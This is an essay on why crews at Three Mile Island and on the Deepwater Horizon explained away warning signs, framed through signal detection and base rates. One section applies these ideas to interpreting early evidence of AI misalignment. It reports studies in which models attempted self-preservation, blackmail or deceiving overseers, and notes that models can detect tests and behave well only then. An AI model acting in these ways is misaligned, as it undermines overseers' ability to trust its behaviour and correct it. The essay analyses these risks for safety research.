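# How operators misread warning signs during accidents, and what this means for early evidence of AI misalignment

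## What makes a warning sign ambiguous?

People who run reactors, drilling rigs and airliners can rarely see what they control, so they use instruments and alarms to infer what is happening inside a steel vessel or at the bottom of a well. After several of the worst accidents of the past half century, investigators found that the crew had evidence of the danger, sometimes for hours, but explained it away.

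Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened as designed but then failed to close. A light in the control room went off, which meant only that the valve had been sent a signal to close (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), but the operators concluded that it had shut. Cooling water drained through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Other instruments showed signs of a leak during that time, but the operators attributed some of these to ordinary causes and overlooked the rest.

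Developers of AI systems now have a practical reason to ask how trained people come to misread warning signs, and how often the ordinary explanation is right. In tests, and sometimes in use, they find behaviour that may or may not be the first sign of a system with aims nobody intended, and they have to decide how to interpret it.

Much of the evidence comes from three accidents. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, which allowed severe damage to the core. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, accepted a failed pressure test as proof that their well was sealed. Within hours the well blew out and killed eleven people. On June 1, 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447, bound from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, held the aircraft's nose up while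 the stall warning sounded to indicate that the wings were losing lift. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard.

### Indication and state

An indication is what an instrument shows, and the state is the actual condition of what it monitors. The two usually agree, so an operator can usually rely on an indicator light to tell whether a valve is open or closed. The light misleads only when something fails beyond the point where the instrument takes its reading. At Three Mile Island, the light depended on the electrical command sent to the valve, so it did not show that the valve itself had failed.

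A misread indication is a different problem from a missing one. The panel at Three Mile Island displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but no instrument showed directly that the water was turning to steam. The operators would have had to work that out from the two readings in the middle of an emergency. The temperature reading for the drain pipe below the relief valve was plainly too high, and the operators knew about it but discounted it. A new gauge would fix the missing indication but do little to prevent the misreading.

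A reading that appears in the records after an accident may not have been usable at the time. The Commission found that a few of the relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel, that several instruments had gone off the end of their scales, and that the alarm printer was at one point more than two hours behind events.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Better instruments would not remove all ambiguity, because safe and dangerous conditions can produce the same reading. Signal detection theory addresses this problem. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists later adopted it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to any yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a patient has a tumour, an aircraft wing has a crack or a suitcase contains explosives. The condition is either present or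 absent, and the observer decides yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a danger that the observer recognises. A miss is a danger that the observer is not warned about or does not heed. A false alarm is a warning when there is no danger, and a correct dismissal is a decision to carry on when nothing is wrong.

Their example is glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. Suppose that healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must then come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading of 25 can come from either, however careful the doctor is. The doctor can choose the threshold, the pressure above which to diagnose glaucoma. With a threshold of 30, the doctor misses diseased eyes below 30 and wrongly diagnoses healthy eyes above it. Lowering the threshold catches more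 disease but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the doctor needs a measurement on which the two groups overlap less.

Catching more real cases can mean many more false alarms. In an example that Swets and colleagues give for breast X-rays, a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a 2% threshold, the radiologist catches 95 and wrongly flags 50. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how many healthy women are examined for each one with cancer. Each additional cancer found would bring two additional false alarms if half of the women examined had cancer, and 198 if one in a hundred did.

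The right threshold therefore depends on the situation. It should be lower where the danger is common or where a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. Control-room crews seldom write their threshold down, but they still use one, and an observer can infer it from the signs they let pass.

### Base rate and likelihood ratio

The base rate is how often a dangerous condition occurs, regardless of any particular warning. People tend to ignore it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, shows its effect with a medical test, and the same figures can be applied to an alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds on 99% of the occasions when the condition is present and on 1% of those when it is absent, and the condition is present on one occasion in 10,000. Over a million occasions, the expected counts for the four outcomes are:

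| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Event real (100 occasions) | 99 hits | 1 miss |
| No event (999,900 occasions) | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct dismissals |

The alarm sounds 10,098 times, and 99 of those alarms, just under 1%, are real. An operator who ignored every alarm would therefore be right about 99 times in 100. Axelsson admits finding this result surprising. The alarm is right 99% of the time in both safe and dangerous conditions, but safe occasions are so much more common that false alarms on 1% of them far outnumber real alarms on 99% of the dangerous ones.

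This is normal wherever the danger is rare. Axelsson studied software that watches a computer network for intruders. Suppose a network generates a million log entries a day, and intruders leave 20 of them. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Reducing the share of intrusions it catches from 100% to 70% makes much less difference, since 58% of its alarms would still be real. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion about warnings for drivers. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false positive rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

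It would be a mistake to conclude that such an alarm carries no information. Its weight as evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the sign is if the danger is real than if it is not. Here that is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one works in odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

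Before the alarm, the odds of the event are 1 to 9,999. Afterwards they are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The event is now almost a hundred times more probable, but its probability is still only about 1%.

A second alarm that is equally accurate but works by different means multiplies the odds by 99 again, bringing them to 99 to 101, close to even. A third brings them to about 97 to 1 in favour of the event. An operator who dismisses each new alarm because such alarms are nearly always false is starting again from 1 in 10,000 every time. That reasoning is sound for the first alarm but a serious error by the third, even though the third alarm, taken alone, looks no different from the first.

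The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that one false alarm does not make another more likely. Two gauges that share a faulty sensor, for example, count as only one piece of evidence. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice distorts the estimate.

Moving an alarm's threshold also changes its likelihood ratio. At the stricter setting in the breast X-ray example, a positive result is 4 times as likely with cancer as without it (80/20). At the more lenient setting, it is only 1.9 times as likely (95/50). The lenient setting finds more cancers, but each positive result is weaker evidence of cancer.

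All this assumes that somebody knows the base rate and uses it. By 1979 the American nuclear industry had an estimate from a 1974 government reactor safety study, which had shown that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated. The Commission estimated that the country's reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, long enough that such an accident should have been expected. The regulator had not used the study systematically.

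### Where the ambiguity comes from

One source of ambiguity is an instrument that measures a proxy, something that usually goes along with the state of interest. The valve light is the clearest example. Once the signal to close had been sent, the light would go off whether the valve shut or stuck open, so the unlit light had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no evidence that the valve had closed.

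Ambiguity also arises when several causes produce the same sign. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed a drain pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve. But William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the Commission that the pipe normally read about 198°F and sometimes just over 200°F, which the operators attributed to a slight leak. He also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened briefly. Both explanations were reasonable, and both lowered the likelihood ratio of a hot pipe because they made a hot pipe probable even with the valve shut. However, the recorded temperature reached 285°F, far above anything Zewe remembered from normal running, and a pipe that is only losing leftover heat should cool. The actual temperature and how long it lasted were therefore considerably less ambiguous than the fact that the pipe was hot.

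The remaining source of ambiguity is the number of signals. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. In such an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than people can read and act on them. Each signal might be clear enough to someone with time to study it, but the operators could not tell which ones deserved that time. The number of alarms was also a poor guide to how serious the accident was, because a single failure can set off dozens of related alarms.

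### Early signs of misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that safety measures may still contain such a system, so it is not necessarily out of control.

Researchers cannot measure a model's aims directly, so they infer them from what it writes and does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists attempted self-preservation and blackmail among the behaviours that models have shown in controlled experiments, and describes them as "possible early warnings". Such experiments are a proxy for what a model would do in real use. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results they could confidently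 extend beyond the laboratory.

The same behaviour can also have several causes. Uuk and colleagues left open whether models that deceived their overseers in experiments were pursuing a goal or matching patterns prompted by an artificial set-up. They called the evidence for such deception "weakly plausible", which grades the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, places misaligned behaviour on a scale. Partway along the scale, a model breaks an instruction or conceals information because doing so advances its current task. At the far end, a model has a lasting objective that is incompatible with human control, though CSIS knew of no study that had demonstrated this in a deployed model. A transcript of a model breaking one rule may fit either description.

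Good behaviour in tests is also ambiguous, because models can now often detect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). The Singapore Consensus concludes that this has made test results less trustworthy. If a misaligned model would behave well whenever it recognised a test, a clean result is nearly as probable with misalignment as without it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, like that of the valve light.

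AI developers have less to go on when estimating base rates than reactor engineers did in 1979, who had about 400 reactor-years to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine whether and how the capabilities and propensities of today's models would scale to a loss of control. Readers of the same experiment therefore start with very different estimates of how likely misalignment is. Suppose two readers agree that a result is 99 times more probable from a misaligned model than from an aligned one. A reader who initially put the probability of misalignment at 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about 1%, while one who started at 1 in 10 would raise it to about 92%.

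## Why did the Three Mile Island operators cut back the cooling water?

The operators cut back the emergency cooling water because a gauge suggested the system was nearly overfull, and their training had stressed that overfilling was dangerous. The gauge was working, but it measured the water in only one tank, which was filling while the reactor lost water.

A pressurised water reactor has two water circuits. Pumps drive the water of the primary circuit past the hot fuel in the core and then through the steam generators, where it heats the water of the secondary circuit through the walls of thin tubes. The secondary water boils, its steam drives a turbine, and pumps return the condensed steam to the steam generators as feedwater. The primary water is far above its ordinary boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure, a little over 2,100 pounds per square inch (psi)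 at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the primary circuit by a pipe, maintains this pressure. It holds water with steam above it, and the steam compresses when the water expands. If the pressure climbs too high, a pilot-operated relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens and releases steam through a pipe into a drain tank. Operators can shut off this path with a second valve, the block valve.

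No instrument measured the water level in the core. The crew inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, which is a good guide as long as liquid fills the rest of the circuit.

### The first eight minutes

Four men ran the control room that night: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the shift foreman Frederick Scheimann, and the operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry, headed by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. They worked for the Essex Corporation, which studied how well equipment suits its users. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from photographs, and the crew walked them through its actions.

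The accident began in the secondary circuit. Workers were trying to clear used resin from a polisher, a unit that purifies the feedwater, when water got into the air line that operated the polisher's valves. The valves shut, and at about 4:00 a.m. the feedwater pumps lost their supply and stopped. The turbine stopped with them. The primary circuit could no longer shed its heat properly, so its pressure rose, and after about three seconds the relief valve opened at 2,255 psi. At eight seconds, with the pressure at 2,355 psi, the reactor shut down automatically. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced a few per cent of full-power heat, enough to wreck a core without water. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 2,205 psi, about 12 seconds into the accident.

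Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because someone had earlier left two valves closed. An operator saw that the pumps were running and had no particular reason to check the valves, which normally stayed open. A tag hung over one valve's status lights. By the time he found the valves closed, at about 4:08, the steam generators had boiled dry.

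In the meantime, at about 4:02, the primary pressure fell to 1,640 psi and the reactor's emergency water supply, high pressure injection, started automatically, pumping in 1,000 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone. But the water in the pressurizer, which had dropped to 158 inches within the first minute, passed its normal upper limit of 260 inches before 4:04 and was still rising. About a minute later the operators stopped one injection pump and throttled the valves, which cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They also drew water out of the circuit faster.

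### Why the level rose

The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so as steam escaped, water from the rest of the circuit moved up into the tank. By about 4:06 the pressure had fallen so far that the hot water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed still more water into the pressurizer. For most of the next hour the gauge read between 380 and 395 inches, where 400 meant completely full, while the total amount of water in the circuit fell.

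Most other leaks in the primary circuit would have drained the pressurizer, so the emergency procedure for a loss of coolant listed low pressure and a low water level as the symptoms. The operators had learned to expect both. Instead they saw low pressure and a high level, a combination that no procedure explained. They misjudged the likelihood ratio by taking the high level as evidence against a leak, when they should have expected a high level if the leak was at the relief valve.

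The plant's technical specifications also prohibited the operators from letting water fill the pressurizer completely, except during pressure tests. Operators say a pressurizer is "going solid" when it is about to fill with water and lose its steam cushion. Water hardly compresses, so without the cushion a small change in temperature or pumping can make the pressure jump, which may damage pipes and valves. Malone and colleagues found that the operators' training had led them to watch the water level almost exclusively and neglect the pressure. The operators also believed that the core was covered as long as there was water in the pressurizer.

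Cutting back injection was also familiar to the operators. After earlier turbine shutdowns, the pressure had sometimes dropped far enough to start injection, and they had learned to bypass it. Their instructors had also told them to reset the emergency system quickly, before it could inject sodium hydroxide into the reactor. M. L. Beers of the operating company's training division agreed in a deposition to the President's Commission that the procedure had no criteria for throttling injection in these circumstances, and that an operator would fall back on general training about the pressurizer level.

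Practice on a simulator might have shown the crew where that training failed. But simulation took up only 5% of their training time, and they had never seen the pressurizer lose its steam cushion in a simulated accident. Relief valves of the same kind had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which also made Three Mile Island's. One of these failures was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977, where the operators also interfered with injection as the pressurizer's water level rose. Babcock & Wilcox had not told its customers about these failures, so the crew did not know the failure rate that would have made a stuck valve one of the first things to suspect.

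### The relief-valve light

The crew considered the relief valve early on. Malone and colleagues assume that an operator checked its indicator around the time the level passed 260 inches, saw that the light was off and ruled out the valve as the cause.

The light was a single red lamp, and according to its label, the valve was open when the lamp was on. But the lamp responded to the electrical signal sent to the valve, not to the valve's position, so it could not show whether the valve had jammed after receiving the signal.

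The relief valve had also stuck open about a year before the accident, and the plant responded by installing this light in the control room. An American military design standard of the time, which Malone and colleagues used for comparison, ruled out this sort of indicator. Under the standard, designers could not use an unlit lamp to mean that all was well, and a change in a display had to reflect a change in the equipment's actual condition, not just the operation of a control.

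For more than two hours the crew accepted that the valve was closed, so they needed another explanation for every sign of escaping water.

### How the crew explained the other signs

They had little time for the question at first. From a few minutes after the start until about 5:00, Zewe and one of the two operators were busy with the secondary circuit, trying to restore the steam generators and keep a condensate tank from flooding. Their work on the tank failed because of a faulty valve. From past experience, the crew also expected trouble in the secondary circuit rather than the primary one.

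Zewe and his crew attributed the heat in the relief valve's drain pipe to a slight leak they already knew about and to the valve's brief opening at the start of the accident. The leak had made a warm pipe seem normal. The plant's procedures called for closing the block valve whenever the pipe exceeded 130°F, but the block valve was still open on March 28, even though the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks. If the staff had followed the rule, the plant would not have lost water through the relief valve when it stuck open that morning. The operators also had no guidance on how hot the pipe should get after the relief valve opened, or how fast it should cool.

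Low pressure was one of the two listed symptoms of a leak, and it persisted. An hour into the accident, the pressure was 1,100 psi or less, half the normal value, although the crew were adding and removing water at what they considered normal rates. They thought the pressurizer had lost its steam cushion and could no longer maintain pressure, which was at least consistent with its high water level. The operators had received no specific training on the dangers of boiling in the core, so they were poorly prepared to infer from their readings that it was happening.

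Steam from the relief valve filled the drain tank until its safety diaphragm burst, and water then ran into the sump at the bottom of the reactor building. The procedure for a failed relief valve listed the tank's pressure and temperature as primary symptoms. But the tank's instruments were on a panel outside the main operating area, and an operator who walked over to them saw only the current values, because no chart recorded earlier readings.

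The crew knew about the water in the sump but attributed it to the wrong source. It was coming from the relief valve, but they suspected that primary water was leaking into one of the two steam generators, the B generator, and from there into the building. The level in that generator had kept rising after they shut its control valves. When they isolated it at about 5:27, the pressure in the building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm their theory. Isolating the generator also led to another mistake. At about 5:34 the A generator boiled dry while an operator increased the feedwater to the isolated B generator. Malone and colleagues think that he had probably used the wrong control on a panel that reversed the order of A and B from one pair of valves to the next.

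From about 4:22, alarms indicated that the pumps circulating the primary water were vibrating. They were vibrating because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The crew treated the vibration as a threat to the pumps. The rules required them to stop the pumps before the pressure fell to 1,200 psi, but stopping them would end the forced flow that was carrying heat out of the core. They kept all four running until 5:14, when they stopped two, and stopped the other two at 5:41. They had hoped the water would then circulate on its own, but there was too much steam in the circuit, and much of the core was soon uncovered. The vibration displays were seven feet above the floor and about 20 feet from the pump controls, too far away for an operator at the controls to read them accurately.

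Operators add boron to the primary water because it absorbs neutrons, which limits the chain reaction. Shortly after 5:14, an analysis found 700 parts per million of boron in the coolant, although the water going in contained more than 1,000. A second analysis, at about 5:30, found 400 to 500. The neutron detector readings were also rising. Boiling accounts for both changes. Condensed steam, which carries almost no boron, diluted the samples, and with less water around the core, more neutrons reached the detectors. Taken at face value, however, the readings suggested that the chain reaction might be starting again.

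Most of these explanations were plausible at the time, and some were partly true. But the crew needed a separate explanation for almost every reading, even though a single open valve would have explained nearly all the readings.

### More than 100 alarms

The President's Commission described a flood of alarms in the control room. Malone and colleagues counted 750 annunciators there, the labelled windows that light up when something goes out of range. The designers had not arranged them by function or priority, or colour-coded them. Malone and colleagues judged that the annunciators were of no real use to the operators during the first 150 minutes of the accident.

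A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms showing in the control room. A lit alarm was therefore weak evidence that anything needed attention, and the operators had to pick out each new alarm from dozens of old ones.

A printer listed the alarms in order, which could have helped the crew work out what had failed first, but it ran far behind. With a delay of an hour and a half, a page printed at 6:00 would have listed the alarms from 4:30. The President's Commission reported that the printer also jammed at one point and that part of the record was lost.

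The other displays were little better. A short operator standing in front of the upright panels could not see 503 of their 1,900 displays. The operators themselves had made 800 changes to the labels. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but had never solved the problem. An operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company made no changes.

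The flood of alarms explains the crew's errors in the first few minutes better than those in the next two hours. By about 5:00 the crew knew about the low pressure, the hot drain pipe and the water in the sump. They had found the important readings despite the alarms but misinterpreted them.

### Who found the open valve

Brian Mehler, the supervisor of the next shift, arrived in the control room at about 6:00. He suspected that the relief valve was leaking and had the block valve closed. The evidence was that the relief valve's drain pipe was hotter than the pipes from the neighbouring safety valves. The crew had been explaining away its temperature since the start. An hour into the accident, it had been about 280°F, while the other pipes had been about 220°F. Leftover heat in the area might have warmed all the pipes, but it could hardly explain why one was 60 degrees hotter than the rest.

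Malone and colleagues put the closing of the block valve at 2 hours and 18 minutes after the accident began, four minutes earlier than the President's Commission did. The pressure in the building dropped immediately, and the pressure in the primary circuit began to rise. When the crew had isolated the B steam generator earlier, the building pressure had dropped only slightly and the primary pressure had not begun to rise.

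Malone and colleagues thought it important that people who were "fresh to the problem" had recognised the open valve and made several of the other correct decisions. They explained this by what psychologists call set, a temporary readiness to notice some things and overlook others. The night crew had judged each reading against what they had recently seen the plant do, and a newcomer had less of that history to overcome. This is an early account of what later researchers call a fixation error. The evidence here is imperfect because Frederick gave two versions of the decision in testimony. He said in one that the incoming supervisor suggested closing the block valve, and in the other that the operators closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

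Lack of ability is a less likely explanation. Zewe had the highest score of all the plant's operators on the most recent requalification examination, and both control room operators scored in the upper half. Malone and colleagues blamed the errors on the control room, the procedures and the training, but other investigators disputed this.

### Signs that the core was damaged

Closing the block valve stopped the leak, but no one yet knew how much damage it had done. Radiation alarms sounded at about 6:30, and plant staff declared a site emergency at 6:54. Even then, the managers and engineers who had taken charge were slow to accept that the core was badly damaged, and they too found innocent explanations for the evidence.

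Sensors measured the temperature at the top of the core. The plant's computer printed question marks for any reading above 700°F, so technicians measured the sensors' signals directly that morning. Some readings were above 2,000°F and others were only about 200°F. The low readings looked impossible, and the engineer in charge of the instruments concluded that the whole set was unreliable. But a core hot enough to produce the high readings would also have destroyed some of the sensors, so this mixture of readings was to be expected if the damage was real. The President's Commission later estimated that fuel temperatures in the upper part of the core may have exceeded 4,000°F.

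At about 1:50 in the afternoon, hydrogen ignited in the reactor building. The pressure there jumped by 28 psi, and people in the control room heard a thud. The hydrogen came from a reaction between steam and the zirconium cladding around the fuel. That reaction is rapid only when the cladding is extremely hot, so the pressure spike was strong evidence that the core had been uncovered. Staff attributed the thud to a ventilation damper slamming shut and the spike to a possible instrument or electrical fault. A fault in the chart recorder alone was unlikely, because the surge had also started the building's emergency water sprays. But few of the staff had any reason to think of hydrogen less than ten hours into an accident. During licensing, the company had maintained, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had agreed, that even after a large pipe break hydrogen would not build up to a significant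 level in the building for weeks.

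## Why did the Deepwater Horizon crew accept a failed pressure test?

The operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that measured the water in the core, but the crew of the Deepwater Horizon directly tested whether the cement at the bottom of their well was keeping oil and gas out. For three hours on the evening of April 20, 2010, the pressure readings indicated that it was not. The crew discussed the readings at length but accepted the test anyway, because they had an explanation for the pressure and because a second pipe, which should have shown the same pressure, showed none.

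BP planned the Macondo well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew. Two BP well site leaders, Bob Kaluza by day and Don Vidrine by night, represented the company on board and had the final say on whether a test had passed. The fullest account of the test is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. It has little evidence of what the men said to each other, because several of them died that night and neither well site leader would speak to the Commission. For the conversations, it relies mainly on BP's interview notes and the testimony of Lee Lambert, a BP trainee. The pressure readings are more reliable, because the rig was sending data ashore until the first explosion.

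### What the test measures

The Macondo well lay under nearly 5,000 feet of water and reached 18,360 feet below sea level. During drilling, heavy mud fills the hole and the riser, the wide pipe that connects the seabed to the rig, and its weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. By April 20 the drilling was finished and the rig was due to leave. Another rig would later prepare the well for production. Before leaving, the crew had to replace the upper part of the mud with lighter seawater. The cement they had pumped to the bottom of the well the night before would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

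A negative pressure test creates this condition while the crew can still reverse it. They take the weight of the mud off the well, open a pipe at the rig to bleed off any leftover pressure, then close the pipe and watch. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero and nothing more flows out. If pressure returns or fluid keeps flowing, something is entering the well from the rock. The crew can then pump the mud back in or close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed.

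The pressure that a column of fluid exerts at its base depends on its density and depth:

pressure in psi = 0.052 × density in pounds per gallon × depth in feet

The crew was to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) gives the weight of the mud as 14.17 pounds per gallon and that of the seawater as 8.6. A column one inch square and one foot tall holds about 0.052 gallons, so mud exerts 0.052 × 14.17 × 8,367, or about 6,165 psi, at that depth, and seawater exerts about 3,740 psi. The test therefore reduced the pressure on the well by roughly 2,420 psi. BP's instruction to the rig gave the difference as 2,350 psi, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

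The crew had already run a different pressure test that morning, and the well had passed. They raised the pressure inside the well to 2,700 psi and held it for 30 minutes to see whether anything leaked out. But a rubber plug shielded the cement at the bottom from that pressure, so the well could have passed no matter how bad the cement was. The result was no better evidence about the cement than the unlit light at Three Mile Island was about the valve.

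Earlier evidence also gave reason to doubt the cement. The Chemical Safety Board points out that a 2007 government study had found cementing to be the most common contributing factor in offshore blowouts between 1992 and 2006. Before the cement job at Macondo, the crew needed nine attempts to get mud circulating through the bottom of the well. The mud then circulated at 340 psi, although BP's model had predicted 570.

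### Pressure that kept coming back

At about 3 p.m., the crew began preparing for the test by pumping seawater down the drill pipe, which hung inside the well, to push the mud up past the blowout preventer and into the riser. They pumped a buffer fluid called a spacer between the mud and the seawater. Shortly before 5 p.m., they closed the annular preventer, a thick rubber ring in the blowout preventer that squeezes around the drill pipe. The closed ring was supposed to keep the weight of the fluid in the riser off the well below.

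Gauges on the rig showed the pressure in the drill pipe and in the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs down outside the riser to the blowout preventer. With the valves open, both pipes led to the same space below the ring. The National Commission compares them to two straws in one glass of water.

The first drill pipe reading, 2,325 psi, was about 700 psi too high, which could have meant that some of the heavy spacer was still below the ring. Nobody in the drill shack, the cabin from which the driller runs the well, seems to have calculated what the pressure should be. The crew bled the drill pipe to 1,250 psi to match the kill line and then opened the valve connecting the kill line to the well. The two pressures should have stayed equal, but the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi and the pressure in the kill line fell to 645 psi.

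The crew then tried to bleed the drill pipe to zero. Over the next hour they bled it three times, and each time the pressure returned:

| Time of bleed | Lowest drill pipe pressure | Drill pipe pressure after closing |
|---|---|---|
| About 4:58 p.m. | 260 psi | 1,262 psi |
| About 5:27 p.m. | 0 psi | 773 psi, still rising when the crew bled it again |
| About 5:53 p.m., through the kill line | Almost 0 psi | 1,400 psi |

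The first return of pressure had a harmless explanation that was at least partly true. At about 5:10 p.m. the men shone a flashlight down the riser and saw the fluid level dropping. Spacer was leaking past the rubber ring into the well. They tightened the ring and topped up the riser, and the level held.

After that, the leak could no longer explain the test results. On the second bleed, witnesses saw about 15 barrels of seawater come out of the drill pipe. BP's investigators calculated that a sealed well would have released only about 3.5, and concluded that oil and gas probably first entered the well at this point. On the third bleed, water was still spurting from the kill line when the crew closed it. The drill pipe pressure then climbed for more than half an hour and settled at 1,400 psi. According to the National Commission, that is roughly the pressure the reservoir would have produced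 at the rig with no cement at the bottom of the well.

### The bladder effect

The men recognised that the 1,400 psi reading needed explaining. According to the BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher who supervised the drilling crew on the night shift, offered the explanation. In his account, the heavy mud and spacer in the riser pressed down on the closed rubber ring, which flexed and passed some of the pressure to the water underneath. The water then carried that pressure up the drill pipe to the gauge. The men called this the "bladder effect" or "annular compression". On this view the pressure was real but harmless, because the ring transmitted pressure without letting fluid through, so the cement far below could still be sound.

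Anderson reportedly told the two well site leaders that this happened all the time, and the driller, Dewey Revette, agreed he had seen it before. Kaluza later told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen it so often, it must be real. Lambert asked about it and accepted the answer, though after the blowout he agreed it made no sense.

Anderson and Revette both died in the explosion, so neither could give his own account. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana inferred that the theory had more likely started with Kaluza than with Anderson. The court cited Lambert's testimony that he had asked Kaluza whether the effect was possible and that Kaluza had said yes. It also noted that Kaluza's account of the effect after the accident was more detailed than the one Anderson had supposedly given. Men from both companies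 accepted the theory, whoever thought of it first.

Every industry expert who spoke to the National Commission said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, the crew could have ruled it out from their own readings. Water hardly compresses, so if a bulging ring had squeezed the water below it, letting out a small amount would have relieved the pressure. The crew let out many barrels and the pressure kept returning, so something had to be adding fluid to the well, which a sealed ring cannot do. The explanation was still appealing because rubber does flex, the riser held a great weight of fluid, and the ring had been leaking earlier that evening.

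The bladder effect theory also failed to explain the kill line reading. Squeezed water pushes equally in every direction, so an effect strong enough to put 1,400 psi on the drill pipe should have put about the same pressure on the kill line.

### How a second pipe produced a pass

Vidrine was uneasy about the pressure. He told BP's investigators that he had talked about it for so long that the drilling crew found it funny. He then insisted on a new test, this time on the kill line. The stated reason was that BP's permit specified testing there. The National Commission doubts that this was the only reason, since the crew had already ignored the permit by testing on the drill pipe first, and suspects that the first results worried Vidrine.

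The crew pumped a little water into the kill line to make sure it was full, then opened it at the rig. Less than a barrel came out. They watched the open line for 30 minutes from about 7:15 p.m. and saw no flow. At 7:55 p.m., although the drill pipe gauge still read 1,400 psi, the well site leaders declared the test a success, and the drilling crew agreed.

On its own, the kill line result would have been a pass. But both pipes were supposed to be open to the same space, so their disagreement meant that at least one was not showing the pressure in the well. A blocked kill line would stay dry whether or not the cement was holding, so the lack of flow was weak evidence until someone had ruled out a blockage. The 1,400 psi on the drill pipe was much stronger evidence, because it had built up after repeated bleeding and nobody had a workable explanation for how a sealed well could produce it.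 The crew nevertheless relied on the weaker evidence. The District Court found that they would not have misread the test if they had kept it on the drill pipe.

Their idea of a pass made the failed test easier to accept. Kaluza, Vidrine and Brian Morel, a BP engineer who worked on the plans, all described the criterion as flow or no flow, which left out pressure. By that standard, no flow from the kill line meant the test had passed, and the pressure on the drill pipe was only an oddity.

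The spacer may be the reason the kill line stayed dry. BP had on board two unused batches of lost circulation material, a thick fluid that plugs cracks in rock, which would have had to go ashore as hazardous waste. BP and its drilling-fluid contractor, M-I SWACO, reasoned that they could legally dump the material in the sea once it had passed through the well. So BP combined the batches and used them as the spacer, pumping 454 barrels when about 200 would normally be enough. The National Commission found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before. At 16 pounds per gallon, it was almost twice as dense as seawater, so it tended to sink back through the water that was pushing it upwards. M-I SWACO had also warned BP that the mixture could congeal in narrow passages, and the kill line was only about three inches across.

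The District Court concluded that spacer had probably clogged the kill line. BP's investigators considered that possible but also suggested someone had left a valve closed. When workers cut the line in May, they found no blockage at the cut. The closed-valve explanation also has a problem, because the crew had used the line earlier in the evening and would have had to shut the valve and forget about it almost at once. The National Commission thought the exact cause might never be known.

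Even without a clog, the spacer spoiled the test. Its extra weight below the ring pressed down on the well, so the test put less load on the cement than it was supposed to. The crew knew that fluid had leaked past the ring. They could have opened the ring, pumped in more seawater to drive the spacer out and started again, which would have taken some time.

### A test without a pass mark

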